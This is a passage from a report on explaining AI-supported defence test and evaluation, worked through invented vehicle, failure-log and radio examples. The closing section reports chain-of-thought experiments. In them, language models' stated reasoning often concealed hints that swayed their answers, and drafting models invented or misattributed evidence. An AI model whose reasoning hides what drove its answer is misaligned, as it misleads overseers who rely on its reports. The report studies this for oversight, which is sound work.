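where *g* imitates the simulation and *d* is the correction. With a handful of shots, *d* is well supported only near the conditions in which somebody fired.

Aerospace engineers have the same problem with wind tunnels and flight tests. *Open-Source High-Speed Flight Surrogate Modeling Framework* (Korenyi-Both, Falkiewicz and Jones, 2024) proposes surrogates that combine engineering formulas, simulation, wind-tunnel results and flight tests for vehicles that travel much faster than sound. A reviewer of such a model should ask how much a given prediction depends on each source. The usual explanation methods don't measure this, because they divide the output among inputs such as fragment mass. They can show that mass mattered a great deal, but not whether the model learned this from a real shot or from simulation code.

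### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

In an invented example, a surrogate has four predictions for the kill probability when an artillery fragment hits an armoured vehicle.

| | Standard armour | Thin armour |
|---|---|---|
| Light fragment | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Heavy fragment | 0.35 | 0.60 |

A reviewer wants to know why the model gives 0.60 for a heavy fragment and thin armour. The most common tool for this is Shapley attribution, which is based on a game-theory method for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Lundberg and Lee adapted it to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP. The inputs are the players, and the payoff is the difference between this prediction and a reference prediction.

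As *Machine learning enabled design of sustainable alloys considering real world constraints* (2026) sets out, the share of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! ] × [ *f*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*S*) ].

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*, including the empty group. The size of the group is |*S*|, and *f*(*S*) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in *S* are known. With a single reference case, *f*(*S*) is the output when the inputs in *S* have their actual values and the rest keep their reference values. The second bracket is the change in the output when *i* joins the group. The first bracket is a weight that makes the sum equal the average change *i* makes when the inputs are switched from reference to actual values one at a time, taken over every possible order.

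The reference case is the light fragment and standard armour, with a prediction of 0.20. Switching the fragment first raises the prediction by 0.15 to 0.35, and switching the armour then raises it by 0.25 to 0.60. In the opposite order, the armour adds 0.10 and the fragment adds 0.30. Each input's share is the average of its two contributions, which is 0.225 for the fragment and 0.175 for the armour. The method is attractive in a report because the shares add up to 0.40, the full difference between 0.60 and 0.20.

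The sum hides an interaction that an armour engineer would want to see. On its own the heavy fragment adds 0.15 and the thin armour adds 0.10, so without any interaction the two together would bring the prediction to 0.45. The model predicts 0.60. The other 0.15 appears only when a heavy fragment meets thin armour, perhaps because that combination reaches the fuel. Shapley attribution assigns 0.075 of it to each input, following a rule for fairness between players that is unrelated to how metal fails.

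Analysts can calculate the interaction separately. *Interpreted machine learning in fluid dynamics* (2021) describes SHAP interaction values, which replace the list of shares with a grid. For this vehicle, the grid would show 0.15 for the fragment alone, 0.10 for the armour alone, and 0.075 in each of the two cells for their interaction. Those two cells total 0.15, so the grid shows that the combination matters as much as the fragment alone, which a chart with two bars doesn't show.

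The calculation also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Two inputs form four groups, but the 23 inputs in the penetration-depth model form more than eight million. For many kinds of model, the software therefore estimates the shares from a sample.

### What is to blame for the 0.60?

If the reference is instead a light fragment and thin armour, the model predicts 0.30 for it. The disputed case also has thin armour, so switching the armour changes nothing and its share is zero. The fragment receives all of the remaining 0.30. The armour's share of the explanation has fallen from nearly half to zero, although the model and its prediction for the disputed case have not changed.

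A supplier of thin armour would presumably prefer the second chart. A rival could choose a third reference, a heavy fragment and standard armour at 0.35, which attributes 0.25 to the armour and nothing to the fragment. All three attributions are correct, so a reviewer who asks what accounts for the 0.60 also needs to specify a comparison, and she should choose one that fits her decision. If she is choosing between armour kits for a known threat, she should hold the fragment fixed and vary the armour. If the armour is already on the vehicle and intelligence analysts report a new shell, she should hold the armour fixed and vary the fragment.

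In practice the reference is often an average over a set of cases, which makes the choice of reference harder to notice. *Explainable, Interpretable & Trustworthy AI for Intelligent Digital Twin* (2023) uses the model's average output over its training data as the starting point, and warns that SHAP values are sensitive to the reference data. Suppose the reference cases for the vehicle all involve light fragments, and 80% of them have thin armour. Averaging the shares over those cases gives the fragment 0.285 and the armour 0.035. An engineer who saw that chart might conclude that the armour hardly matters, but its share is small only because thin armour was common in the reference data. An assessment that includes a SHAP chart should state the reference beside it, and analysts should fix the reference before they know which answer it would support.

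Real inputs also tend to be correlated. For example, a shell that throws heavier fragments may throw them at different speeds. If the calculation switches the mass but leaves the speed at its reference value, it may give the surrogate a combination that no shell produces. The shares would then depend partly on predictions that nobody has evidence to support. Analysts can reduce the problem by switching mass and speed together as one input, but then they can't tell which of the two mattered.

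### What standard armour would change

An official deciding what to buy may care more about lowering the 0.60 than about dividing it up. The counterfactual explanation for this case is that standard armour would lower the prediction from 0.60 to 0.35. With a hit probability of 0.5, this would raise the chance of survival from 0.70 to 0.825.

The improvement of 0.25 is larger than the armour's Shapley share of 0.175. A reader who treated the share as the benefit of replacing the armour would underestimate that benefit by 30%, because replacing the armour removes the whole interaction but the share includes only half of it. Switching to a light fragment would help even more, lowering the prediction to 0.30, but a counterfactual is useful only if the buyer controls what it changes, and the enemy chooses the fragment.

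Even then, "standard armour lowers 0.60 to 0.35" describes how the surrogate's output changes when someone enters a different value for the armour. It could be false of the vehicle for several reasons. The simulated plate might have had perfect welds. The training cases with standard armour might also have had better-protected fuel tanks, so that the model attributed the tanks' effect to the armour. Or the surrogate might be inaccurate when two inputs are both extreme, because training cases there are often sparse.

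Each possibility calls for different evidence. Analysts can rerun the original simulation with only the armour changed, which would expose an error in the surrogate. They can compare the vehicles in the training records to see whether the tanks differed. Testing the welds requires firing fragments at welded plates, and preferably at a complete section of hull. If the plates behave as predicted, the engineers have grounds for a causal claim about the armour, but they would still need to show that stopping a fragment makes the vehicle more likely to survive.

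The rest of the formula also needs checking, because standard armour is heavier and a slower vehicle may be easier to hit. At present the chance that an attack kills is 0.5 × 0.60, or 0.30. With a kill probability of 0.35, the hit probability would have to rise from 0.50 to about 0.86 before the heavier vehicle was no safer. In this example, the armour is therefore very likely worth having on survivability grounds, even if the mobility estimates are poor. If the kill probability had fallen only to 0.55, a rise in the hit probability to 0.55 would have cancelled the gain.

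### Local approximations, sensitivity analysis and readable models

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is the best-known alternative to SHAP for explaining a single prediction. *An Explainable Regression Framework for Predicting Remaining Useful Life of Machines* (2022) describes LIME as perturbing the inputs and analysing how the model's prediction changes. LIME then fits a simple model to the results, counting the points closest to the case in question most heavily. This simple model is usually a weighted sum of the inputs, and its weights are the explanation. Like SHAP, LIME doesn't need access to the original model's internals, which is useful when a supplier won't provide it.

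The analyst chooses how close a case must be to count in the fit. If the fit uses only the disputed case and the two cases that differ from it by one input, LIME gives the heavy fragment an effect of 0.30 and the thin armour 0.25. These are the correct effects of changing one input at a time, but they add up to 0.55, so the simple model would predict 0.05 for a light fragment and standard armour, where the surrogate predicts 0.20. If all four cases count equally, the effects become 0.225 and 0.175, which in this example equal the Shapley shares from the first reference. Analysts therefore need to state the neighbourhood with a LIME chart, for the same reason that they need to state the reference with a SHAP chart.

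Global sensitivity analysis addresses a broader question, namely which inputs matter most across all the cases the vehicle might face. A common measure, the Sobol' index, is the part of the output's variance that comes from one input:

*Sᵢ* = Var(*E*[*Y* | *Xᵢ*]) ÷ Var(*Y*).

The numerator is the variance of the average output as input *i* changes. If both fragment types and both armour types are equally common, the average kill probability is 0.475 for heavy fragments and 0.25 for light ones. Fragment type then accounts for about 58% of the variance, armour for 35%, and their interaction for about 6%. If only one vehicle in ten has thin armour, armour's share drops to 27%, even though thin armour is as dangerous to the crew as before.

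Sensitivity analysis is therefore useful for planning tests, since it can direct money towards measuring the inputs that matter, but it is little help in settling a dispute about one vehicle. *Probabilistic modeling of discrete structural response* (2020) used a surrogate model to find the boundary between impacts that penetrate a composite plate and impacts that don't. Within the ranges that the researchers tried, the speed needed to penetrate was more sensitive to the material's strength along its length than to its resistance to being punched through. An engineer who could afford only one more strength test would therefore measure the strength along the length. But sensitivity analysis can't rank inputs that the model leaves out, such as the weave of the fibres in this simulation.

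The remaining option is a model that needs no separate explanation. For the invented vehicle, one line is enough:

kill probability = 0.20 + 0.15*h* + 0.10*t* + 0.15*ht*,

where *h* is 1 for a heavy fragment and *t* is 1 for thin armour, and each is otherwise 0. A reviewer can read off every prediction, every counterfactual and the interaction, and can recalculate the shares for any reference she likes.

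Rudin's 2019 paper is now the classic argument for models of this kind, but later comparisons have not settled how much accuracy, if any, they lose. An army can measure that loss on its own data. The trial would cost little compared with a live-fire test, and there is little excuse for skipping it when the inputs are a short list of physical measurements. The curves and surfaces that Dimitriadis and colleagues tested would fit this vehicle exactly, since the only interaction is between two inputs. Real fragments may be harder to model, because if the danger depends on mass, speed and angle all at once, a model limited to pairs will miss some of it. Even for this vehicle, an equation can be too simple. Without the last term, it predicts 0.45 for the worst case instead of 0.60, which understates the risk.

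SHAP charts can still be useful for readable models. The 2023 digital-twin paper, which predicts how long machines will last, applied SHAP to a neural network and to three more readable models, including a decision tree. A reviewer can compare a small tree's chart with its branches to see whether the chart misleads, but checking whether an explanation of the neural network is faithful takes separate tests. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Decision Support*, which describes a project funded by the US Air Force, states that current explanation techniques "tend to be untrustworthy". The laboratory has some interest in saying so because it is trying to build better ones, but the invented vehicle shows how easily a correct calculation can mislead.

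### Machine learning in published vulnerability studies

Kulkarni and colleagues' work is the closest published match to an acquisition assessment. They trained surrogates on detailed physics simulations of ground vehicles for use in the analysis of alternatives, the stage at which officials compare possible solutions before choosing one. Their abstract reports the gain in speed but no error rate or method for explaining a prediction. Quick, rough answers are easier to defend at this stage than later because live-fire tests are still to come. But if officials reject a good design because of a surrogate's error, the design will never reach those tests, and nobody will discover the mistake.

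In *PoKER*, Dantas, Costa and colleagues (2025) estimated kill probabilities from the attacker's side, to help pilots decide when to fire. They simulated launches of a radar-guided missile at aircraft that might turn away, converted each miss distance into a probability of destroying the target, and trained surrogate models to predict that probability. Vehicle assessments could likewise treat the opponent's reaction as uncertain rather than fixed. However, access to the missile model is restricted for reasons of confidentiality and sovereignty, so an outside reviewer could examine the surrogate models' explanations but could not check the simulation that supplied their data.

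Most of the public data concern plates. *Ballistic limit (V50) database* (Ryan, 2023) collects 1,084 published measurements of the speed at which a projectile has a 50% chance of perforating its target. They cover 11 types of projectile between 7.62 and 30 millimetres, striking aluminium, titanium and steel between 2.6 and 99 millimetres thick, at angles of up to 45 degrees. The list helps a reviewer see which cases the evidence covers. It includes no composites, so the manufacturer with the composite hull could reasonably object to a model trained only on these records.

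In *A machine learning model for predicting the ballistic impact resistance*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a model on 175 cases to predict how much impact energy a fibre-reinforced composite plate would absorb. Its maximum error was 13%. Energy rises with the square of speed, so if a plate stops everything below a certain energy, a 13% error in that energy is an error of six or seven percent in speed, or nearly 60 metres per second for a fragment travelling at 900. That error could change whether the model predicts penetration when a fragment is near the plate's limit, but it wouldn't matter for a much slower fragment.

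To kill a vehicle, a fragment must perforate the armour and then disable something essential. If the chance of perforation is 0.7 and the chance of disabling something essential once inside is 0.5, the kill probability is 0.35. A plate model predicts only the chance of perforation, so its attributions will include the plate's thickness and the projectile but not the fuel line behind the plate that makes the perforation fatal.

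A fragment that perforates an aircraft can cause a kill by starting a fire, and live-fire data have led to working models of this process. *Applying statistical engineering to the development of a ballistic impact flash model* describes how researchers used live-fire tests and statistics to model the flash a missile fragment makes when it strikes an aircraft. Analysts had no suitable model of the flash, and the new one went into use in joint survivability analysis. DSIAC's *NGFM* (2023) describes the Next Generation Fire Model, which estimates the probability that a hit starts a fire in an aircraft's dry bays, the enclosed spaces around its fuel tanks. DSIAC states that version 1.1 covers only a limited set of cases in which steel fragments strike aluminium structures, and a bidder with a composite wing could cite that limit to challenge the model's prediction.

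Speed has long been a goal in this field. *Predicting the terminal ballistics of kinetic energy projectiles using artificial neural networks* (2017), a thesis from Towson University in Maryland, gives as one motive that the US Army's traditional simulations often can't provide quick results on new threats encountered in theatre. Commanders most want a fast answer in those cases, but a trained model also has the least relevant data then, unless the new threat resembles an old one.

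These studies focus much more on making predictions fast and accurate than on explaining them. *Machine learning applied to simulations of collisions between rotating, differentiated planets* gives a fuller example of explanation. The researchers trained surrogates on simulated collisions, then used Sobol' indices to explain the models' overall behaviour and SHAP values to explain individual predictions. To predict the mass of the bodies left after a collision, the models relied on the total mass and the geometry and speed of the impact, while the planets' rotation and internal structure seemed to matter little. The researchers found this largely intuitive. The same two analyses would suit an armoured vehicle, with the advantage that engineers can also test the vehicle by firing at it.

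A damage map, which is an older kind of explanation, may serve reviewers better than either. *Procedure for Fast Ballistic Vulnerability Simulation of Armored Vehicles* (2024) uses detailed impact simulations to help convert a vehicle's protection into an equivalent thickness of standard armour steel, and produces damage maps of a Russian GAZ-2975. An engineer can compare such a map with the drawings and ask why there is a weak patch beside the door. A list of SHAP values doesn't show where the vehicle is weak unless the analysts included location as an input.

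Almost all of this work concerns projectiles, but the systems whose survivability DOT&E found inadequate in fiscal 2025 were mainly vulnerable to cyber attack. Bryant extends the ideas of susceptibility and vulnerability to cyber weapons that affect an aircraft in flight, so the formula may still apply. The training data are a harder problem because attackers, unlike fragments, adapt to defences. An attacker who learns that one route into the software is closed will look for another, so a kill probability learned from past intrusions could be out of date by the time anyone explains it. The MIT Lincoln Laboratory team says it is designing interfaces for cyber vulnerability assessments that are meant to be interpretable.

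## Explaining suitability and integration assessments

A suitability assessment covers weeks or months of ordinary use, whereas a survivability prediction usually concerns a single attack. Much of the evidence for suitability is a log in which crews and mechanics record what broke and how long the repair took. If AI sorts that log, it affects the verdict through many small decisions about individual records, so an explanation has to trace the verdict back to those records.

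### Ten failures and a requirement of 0.82

A common overall measure of suitability is operational availability, the share of time in which a system is ready for use:

availability = uptime ÷ (uptime + downtime).

The Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force (OPTEVFOR) makes availability the central measure in its policy, the *Operational Suitability Evaluation Handbook* (2022). Its testers also judge reliability, ease of repair and the supply of parts, because availability alone does not show why a system is often out of action. The Navy can put more spares on board if mechanics are waiting for parts, but a pump that keeps failing has to be redesigned.

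Suppose each failure of the invented vehicle, which breaks down ten times in 1,000 hours, causes 25 hours of downtime. Its availability is 1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 250), or 0.80. If an AI classifier excludes two of the failures as not the vehicle's fault, downtime falls to 200 hours and availability rises to 1,000 ÷ 1,200, or 0.833. If the requirement is 0.82, the vehicle passes only because of those exclusions.

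The system passes only if both records are excluded. If a reviewer restores either one, downtime is 225 hours and availability is 0.816, just short of the requirement. An explanation of the classifier's general behaviour would not cover the two exclusion decisions that determine the verdict.

The classifier's overall accuracy could be misleading. Suppose its developers tested it on 1,000 old records, of which specialists had attributed 100 to something other than the vehicle. The classifier correctly excluded 80 of those 100 and wrongly excluded 20 of the other 900. It made 40 errors in 1,000, so it was 96% accurate, but one in five of its exclusions was wrong. If the same rate applies here and the errors are independent, the chance that both exclusions are right is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

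Reviewers therefore have to read the two records. One might describe an engine that overheated after the crew ran it past its temperature limit, and the other a vehicle data terminal that was useless because the brigade's server had gone down. OPTEVFOR would treat these cases differently, even though it sounds reasonable to call both "not the vehicle's fault".

Under its rules, a failure doesn't count against reliability if people used the system improperly, even by accident. In one of its examples, which closely resembles the engine record, a checklist omits an engine limit, the operator exceeds the limit, and the engine fails. Testers exclude this failure from the reliability figure, but it may still reveal a deficiency, such as a problem with training or usability. If the classifier outputs only "exclude", the assessment could omit the faulty checklist along with the engine failure.

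A different rule covers the server record. OPTEVFOR counts time lost to the failure of an outside system, or to delays that would not happen outside a test, as neutral, meaning neither uptime nor downtime. Operator error is not on its list of neutral time. Whether a failure counts against reliability can be a separate question from whether its hours count against availability. For example, a system that arrives at a trial already broken accrues downtime, although the earlier failure does not count in the reliability figure. A classifier with one label for both questions could wrongly remove the engine's 25 hours. With those hours restored, the vehicle's availability returns to 0.816 and it fails.

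An attribution over the words of a repair note can help reviewers find cruder mistakes. If the classifier excluded a failure mainly because of the word "operator", and the note reads "operator reported smoke from alternator", the exclusion is probably wrong. Reading every note is quicker than studying attributions when there are only ten records. If there are ten thousand, reviewers could start with the exclusions that remove the most downtime and stop once the rest could not change the verdict.

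The contract may also limit which failures count. OPTEVFOR gives examples from real requirements documents. Under one, failures count only in flight or when the crew intends to fly, and under another, a repeated fault counts only the first time. When such conditions apply, OPTEVFOR's testers must also report results without them. An AI-supported assessment could do the same by printing 0.80 beside 0.833.

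The Department of the Navy (2022) includes failure definitions and scoring criteria among its reliability activities, so an explanation should be able to cite the agreed rule behind each exclusion. Definitions of availability also vary. SARS's *Availability Demonstration*, part of a British reliability manual, quotes a defence standard that counts equipment as available only when it has no performance limitations. A vehicle that could still do its job at reduced speed might count as available to the US Navy but not under the British standard.

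A table that OPTEVFOR already uses could be a model for the explanation. It lists each failure that stopped an essential function, with the date, the subsystem, the repair time and either a deficiency report or a short reason for not writing one. In the sample table, testers wrote no report on a deformed display screen because it had exceeded its design life by more than 40%. For AI-supported scoring, the table would also need to list the excluded failures, each with the classifier's label, the rule, the supporting words in the repair note and the reviewer's decision.

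In the Navy, a scoring board decides whether a failure counts. AI might draft its decisions, and research in this direction has begun. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (Freeman and Kerr, 2024) reports work for DOT&E that includes using language models to help assess suitability, but this is far from showing that a classifier can score failures reliably.

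Even if every record were scored correctly, ten failures in 1,000 hours would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about 5 to 18 per 1,000 hours, which puts availability between 0.69 and 0.89. The trial is therefore too short to show whether the vehicle meets the 0.82 threshold, whichever records are counted. OPTEVFOR tells testers to judge if a result would support the mission, whether or not it meets the threshold, and an official should explain the decision in those terms too.

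The 25 hours also need explaining. Testers often keep spare parts close by so that a breakdown doesn't waste an expensive trial, but OPTEVFOR puts the Navy supply system's average response time at 40 days. If one of the ten repairs had taken an extra 40 days, downtime would have risen by 960 hours and the vehicle's availability would have dropped from 0.80 to 0.45. That would matter far more than the two disputed records. OPTEVFOR allows testers to add a penalty for such delays, but wants them to keep it separate from the delays they observed.

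### Two radios and one timing source

Excluding the server outage is fair to the vehicle's manufacturer, but the crew still had no data for 25 hours. If the server and the terminal had both worked but the connection between them had failed, each supplier could have truthfully reported that its own product was fine. The basic difficulty in explaining an integration assessment is that a system can fail even when each product in it works.

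Suppose a vehicle has two radio links, each of which works 95% of the time, and needs only one. If the links fail independently, both are down 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05), so at least one works 99.75% of the time.

Now suppose both radios depend on the same timing source, which works 98% of the time, and the 95% figure for each link already includes the timing outages. While the timing source is working, each link works 0.95 ÷ 0.98, or about 96.94%, of the time. The chance that at least one works is then

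0.98 × (1 − 0.0306²) ≈ 0.979.

The vehicle is without data for about 21 hours in every 1,000, instead of 2.5. If the 95% came from bench tests with a perfect laboratory clock, the vehicle has data slightly less often, 0.98 × 0.9975, or about 97.8% of the time. An explanation should therefore state what the 95% includes.

Separate explanations of the two radios would hide the problem even if both were correct. Each link is down 5% of the time, and the timing source causes two of those five percentage points. An explanation of either link would attribute 40% of its downtime to timing and 60% to the radio's own faults. Both links are down together 2.09% of the time, and timing causes 2 of those 2.09 points, or about 96%. Adding or averaging the two attributions would not give that figure, because it depends on which faults happen at the same time.

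An engineer who relied on the separate explanations would probably try to improve the radios. Making one of them perfect would raise the figure for the pair only from 97.9% to 98%. A second timing source of the same quality would raise the figure to almost 99.9%, if both radios can switch to that source and the two sources don't share something else, such as a power supply.

OPTEVFOR asks testers to list the subsystems a mission needs, with the number required and the number fitted. Its sample table for a ship lists Link-16, a military data link, as "1 of 2". The entry helps a scoring board recognise that losing one link is not a mission failure, but it doesn't show which components the two links share. A block diagram would show that both radios depend on the same timing source, if somebody drew that source as a single block.

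More elaborate models have the same weakness. Freeman and Kerr describe a simplified computer model of a hypersonic missile, built from models of its parts. A sensitivity analysis found that only two of the four uncertain inputs, body mass and lift-to-drag ratio, contributed significantly to the uncertainty in the missile's final speed, angle and range. But they note that standard methods assume independent inputs, and that using Shapley values to find which component models contribute most still needs study. They had no flight data for the missile, so the ranking describes their model and may not apply to a real weapon.

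Some integration faults cause no outage. A vehicle might send positions that are one second old to map software that treats them as current. At 15 metres per second, the vehicle would appear 15 metres behind its true position. Both systems would meet their specifications, so explaining either one alone would not reveal the fault.

An interface-level explanation would have to state what crosses each connection, in which units and how quickly, and each side's design assumptions about the other. It should also give the software versions, describe what happens when a signal is late or missing, and list everything else that relies on the same source. If AI produced the 99.75% figure, reviewers need to know whether the model was trained on data from periods when both radios were running or combined two separate predictions.

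Logs from both sides of a connection would supply some of this. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) proposes that requirements for AI-enabled products specify activity logging and the protocols for internal and external data transfers. Its checklist concerns AI inside the product, but logs with synchronised times would also let assessors see whether two ordinary radios stopped working at the same time. If the radios timestamp their logs using the shared timing source, a fault in that source may make the timestamps unreliable when assessors need them most.

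### What a linked record can explain

Engineers may have to search two suppliers' manuals to learn that two radios on a real vehicle share a timing source. The Pentagon wants engineers to work from connected digital models instead of separate documents, an approach it calls digital engineering. *Engineering of Defense Systems* (Office of Systems Engineering & Architecture, 2026) describes a "digital thread" that lets models exchange data, and an "authoritative source of truth" made up of the models and their underlying data. Earlier guidance from the Department of Defense (2022) asks organisations to define the traceability, provenance, location and format of such a source. The Department of Defense (2024) also tells each programme to require its contractor to deliver the models and data the programme needs.

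A hypothetical record links a requirement for 99% radio availability to the timing interface, to version 2 of the AI model that predicted 99.75%, and to the trials that supplied the model's data. It also links those trials to version 4 of the timing software. When the supplier releases version 5, an engineer can find every result that depends on version 4 and decide which tests to repeat. She might also discover that one radio passed its trial with version 4 and the other with version 5, so nobody has tested the combination that the army is about to buy.

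The failure log needs the same treatment. If the supplier updated the classifier halfway through the trial, the first five failures and the last five may have been labelled by different standards. If the log stored the version beside each label, analysts could rerun all ten records on one version and see whether any label changed. *Reliability & Maintainability (R&M) Engineering*, from the Pentagon's Defense Acquisition University (DAU), calls for a "realistic, definitive, and uniform basis to determine downtime", which would be hard to provide with two versions of a classifier.

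Freeman and Kerr's team tried out a linked record of this kind by turning a test plan into structured data, with relations such as "verified by" between a requirement and a test. Software could then check the plan for gaps and inconsistencies, and it flagged possible scheduling conflicts. They demonstrated the plan with a Lego robot representing an uncrewed vehicle that would help move troops and cargo across a minefield. In a mock design review with DOT&E representatives, they showed how a problem found in a test or simulation could lead to changes in the design and in later tests. The demonstration is evidence that the links can be built, but it doesn't show that they improve purchases. Freeman and Kerr recommend trying the digital test plan on a real programme to see whether it works at that scale.

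The links are good for tracing where a number came from, but they do not explain why the model produced it. A "verified by" link shows only that somebody connected a test to a requirement, not that the test was demanding enough. A record described as "authoritative" is official but can still be wrong.

Missing links are a more serious problem. If both radios' models include the timing source, an engineer can search for anything that every backup depends on and find it in seconds. If each supplier's model covers only its own radio, the same search finds nothing, and the engineer may take that as a sign that the radios are independent. Freeman and Kerr report that officials can use their dashboards without understanding how the tools work. This is convenient, but an official who saw "99.75%: requirement met" would have little reason to look for a connection missing from the record.

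### An assurance case for the radios

Somebody still has to argue that the evidence in the record supports the decision. Engineers use an assurance case, a structured argument from evidence to a claim, to set out each step so that others can challenge it. Here is an invented assurance case for the two radios.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | At least one radio link works 99% of the time on the missions in the requirement. |
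| Conditions | Two named radios, version 4 of the timing software, and the terrain in the requirement. |
| Test evidence | Each link worked 95% of the time in its own field trial. |
| AI output | A model trained on those trials predicts that at least one link will work 99.75% of the time. |
| Reasoning | One link is enough, so the claim holds if the two rarely fail together. |
| Doubt about the AI output | The trials ran the radios separately, so the model has no data on faults that stop both. |
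| Test of the doubt | Run both radios together and switch off each thing they share, starting with the timing source. |

The doubt is useful because it identifies what the training data lack and suggests a test that the claim could fail. A general doubt, such as "AI models may be inaccurate", would apply to any model and wouldn't tell the testers what to test. Here, they can switch off the timing source. If both radios stop, the estimate drops to about 97.9% and the claim fails. The army would then have to change the design, accept a lower figure or look for better evidence about the timing source.

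Running the radios together for a while would be a weaker test. If timing outages last two hours on average, a 100-hour trial has about a 35% chance of including none. Switching off the timing source takes minutes and shows whether both radios depend on it. The engineers would still need the source's own records to learn how often it fails in the field.

The main criticism of assurance cases is that authors can write them to confirm a conclusion they have already reached, choosing favourable evidence and listing only the doubts that are easy to answer. This has happened in defence. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case, an assurance case about safety, had missed the danger. A widespread assumption that the Nimrod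 was safe anyway had undermined the work.

Defenders reply that an ordinary report can have the same bias and make it harder to find. In the radio case, an author could leave out the doubt, but a reviewer would still see that the claim depends on the radios rarely failing together and that no trial ran them together. Defenders also recommend that authors search for reasons the claim might be false, and that somebody else add doubts the author can't delete.

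This is a good reply where reviewers actually check the case. The Nimrod programme had an independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave criticised its performance too, so formal independence does not guarantee a proper review. Length also matters, especially for an office as short of staff as DOT&E. A reviewer can check a single claim about two radios in an afternoon, but may only skim a case for the whole vehicle that is hundreds of pages long.

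### The role of integrators

Somebody has to understand both the radios and the data behind the model to write down the doubt about the timing source. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) uses "integrators" for the people who connect an AI system's developers with its users and fit the system into an organisation. The paper is about AI advice on whether to go to war, so applying its argument to acquisition is an inference. In acquisition, "integrator" can also mean the company that joins a vehicle's parts together.

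In a test office, an integrator could tell the developers of the failure classifier that operator error and outside outages follow different rules, and warn the evaluators that the classifier has only one label for both. Müller and colleagues argue that integrators should join before the developers build the model. The developers could then give the two failure types separate labels from the start, which is easier than correcting the scores after a vehicle has passed.

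She might meet resistance from the evaluators. Müller and colleagues cite a US military planning tool from 2003 whose users kept asking for one simple way to enter a statement and avoided the richer method. Evaluators may similarly prefer a single label and a single availability figure, even when the rules require more.

An integrator may also see a problem and keep quiet about it. Müller and colleagues warn that users such as politicians and senior officers often have more power than integrators, and can overrule them or dismiss those who work as outside consultants. An assurance case lets the integrator formally record a doubt under her own name, though it can't protect her job. Her counterparts in decisions about war can't find out what would have happened otherwise, but she can ask the testers to switch off the timing source and see whether both radios stop.

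## Explaining assessments written by language models

A language model can use test reports to draft an assessment of what the results mean. DOT&E's annual report doesn't describe using one this way, so this section explains how such drafting works in general, using the invented finding that "the vehicle meets its availability requirement in desert conditions".

### From source documents to a draft finding

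This finding would draw on a requirements document and a test report that may run to several hundred pages. Software first converts both to plain text. A scanned table can lose its column headings at this stage, leaving the desert hours and the temperate hours in one unlabelled row.

Many systems then use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches the documents and gives the model only the passages that seem relevant. The software cuts the text into passages and turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the question and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A search for "availability in desert conditions" should find the table of desert results, but it may miss a paragraph on the limits of the trial that mentions neither availability nor the desert. If a finding depends on four passages and the search has an independent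 90% chance of finding each, it finds all four only 66% of the time.

An office could skip the search and put the whole report into the prompt, the text that the model receives. The prompt would then contain all the evidence, but the draft may still not reflect it. Earlier research cited in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) found that language models handle information in the middle of a long text poorly.

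The prompt also contains instructions, which can bias the draft. "Explain why the vehicle meets its requirement" assumes that it does, while "state whether the trial shows that the vehicle meets its requirement" leaves the answer open. A verdict left in the prompt from an earlier draft could bias the new one in the same way.

The model then writes the draft, where it can misstate the evidence, for example by giving the temperate availability as the desert figure. It can also invent evidence. If the requirement mentions 49°C, the draft may state that testers ran the vehicle at 49°C, even though the test report doesn't include that temperature. Finally, a person edits the draft and may replace "measured availability was 0.889 in a 200-hour trial" with "meets the requirement". Someone who reads only the final text can't tell whether the model or the editor made that change.

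Running the model again is a poor way to find out how it produced an assessment. Smith (2025), in *Augmenting Intelligence*, guidance for Navy teams that buy AI systems, warns that generative AI does not reliably retrieve specific data and is unlikely to reproduce the same output. An explanation therefore has to refer to the prompt, retrieved passages and draft from the original run. It should also list the documents that the software searched, because readers can't tell from the retrieved passages what the search missed.

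### Citations, rationales and reasoning text

A draft finding may come with citations, a written rationale and the reasoning text the model produced before its answer. A reviewer can conclude different things from each, although all of them look like reasons.

A reviewer can open the page a citation points to and check the claim without knowing anything about the model. But the citation doesn't show that the model relied on that page. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) notes in its survey of the field that some systems write the text first and look for matching sources afterwards. For many purposes this hardly matters. If page 41 gives the availability as 0.889, the figure is properly sourced, however the model arrived at it.

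A rationale is an argument that the model writes after its verdict, such as "the vehicle meets the requirement because its availability exceeded the threshold and the crew reported no faults due to heat". Because the verdict is already in the text, the model may write an argument that fits the verdict but had no part in producing it. Reviewers can still judge the argument on its merits, but they can't treat it as an account of how the model reached the verdict.

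A model writes its reasoning text, often called a chain of thought, before its answer. Because the model generates each word from the text so far, the reasoning text can influence the answer, unlike a rationale written afterwards. This makes it better evidence of how the model reached a finding, though the model might have given the same answer without it. Reviewers may not see all of the reasoning text, however. Davies and Bearman (2026) note in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that developers have reasons to keep the raw text private, including the risk that competitors will train their own models on it.

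None of the three can replace the evaluator's own account of why she signed the finding.

### Experiments on stated reasoning

Researchers often test whether reasoning text is faithful by adding something to the prompt that sways the answer, then checking whether the text mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023, before the current generation of reasoning models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the biasing features they added, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, systematically influenced the models' answers, but the written explanations didn't mention these features.

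Anthropic published a larger test in 2025, using two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. As Young describes it, the researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, such as an expert's opinion or an apparent answer key in the question's metadata. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude's reasoning text acknowledged it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. The texts that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a reviewer can't take length as a sign of completeness.

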